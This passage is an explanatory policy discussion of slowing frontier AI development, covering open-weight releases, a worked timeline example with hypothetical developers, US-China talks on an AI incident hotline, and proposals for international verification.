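Fewer developers can advance the frontier than can download and adapt an open-weight model, because advancing it takes a great many chips. Governments can also find large data centres more easily than they can trace copies of a file. An agreement about the pace of frontier development might therefore need only the countries and companies with the most compute. Limiting what people do with existing models would involve thousands of organisations, too many for any realistic agreement to include.

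Nobody can withdraw published weights, so an agreement that left room to reconsider a release would have to apply before publication. The American government got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but no government could have arranged the same for GLM-5.3 once Z.ai had published its weights.

A slowdown at the frontier still delays what followers can publish. Suppose followers publish their weights as soon as they reach a dangerous level of capability, 2.7 times Alder's present one. At full speed, Alder reaches that level in 6 months and both followers reach it in 10. If Alder slows to a quarter of its pace, Birch overtakes it and gets there first, after 16 months, followed by Alder after 24 and Cedar after 26. So even though Alder loses its lead, the public gets the dangerous capability 6 months later than it would have at full speed.

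Slowing down would give defenders more time overall but less warning. At full speed, they have four months between the leader's first use of the ability and its publication. In the slow case, they have about two months with Cedar and none with Birch, so with Birch they would have to prepare for the ability before anyone had demonstrated it.

Openness can also make an agreement easier to check. An American evaluator can download a Chinese model and measure it without asking the company for access, whereas a Chinese official cannot check Claude this way. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that openness has another benefit, because if American companies publish their methods for controlling AI, Chinese developers can build them into open models that people use everywhere. The paper recommends sharing this research even if China does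 not reciprocate, but not sharing other technology.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but it did not specify the tools. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

Before talks planned for September, the Center for American Progress proposed that the American and Chinese governments agree on an emergency line for AI safety, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish safety research, and a joint statement from the two presidents. The center thought neither side needed to trust the other. A rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing probably expects such a system to come from an American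 company in a hurry. Xi Jinping had said that AI should always remain under human control.

Chinese state television had already published two principles for the talks: the governments should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and America should prove that any rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its models. Oddly, the American government's voluntary framework for testing new models leaves out Chinese open-weight models, so American closed models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese open ones do.

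Around Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. A hotline can help after an accident and gives both countries' officials a reason to keep talking, but it doesn't slow anyone down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. In November he was still asking for legislation to require evaluators and limit speed, so the accord had evidently not settled either matter.

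Toda's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that even full agreement among democracies would not be enough if the risks are as large as Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, starting before the next major leap in capability, and an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would suit the problem of open weights better than a deal between two governments, since a model published in one country can be downloaded in any other. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that America has about a year, the body would take longer to create than a domestic slowdown could last.
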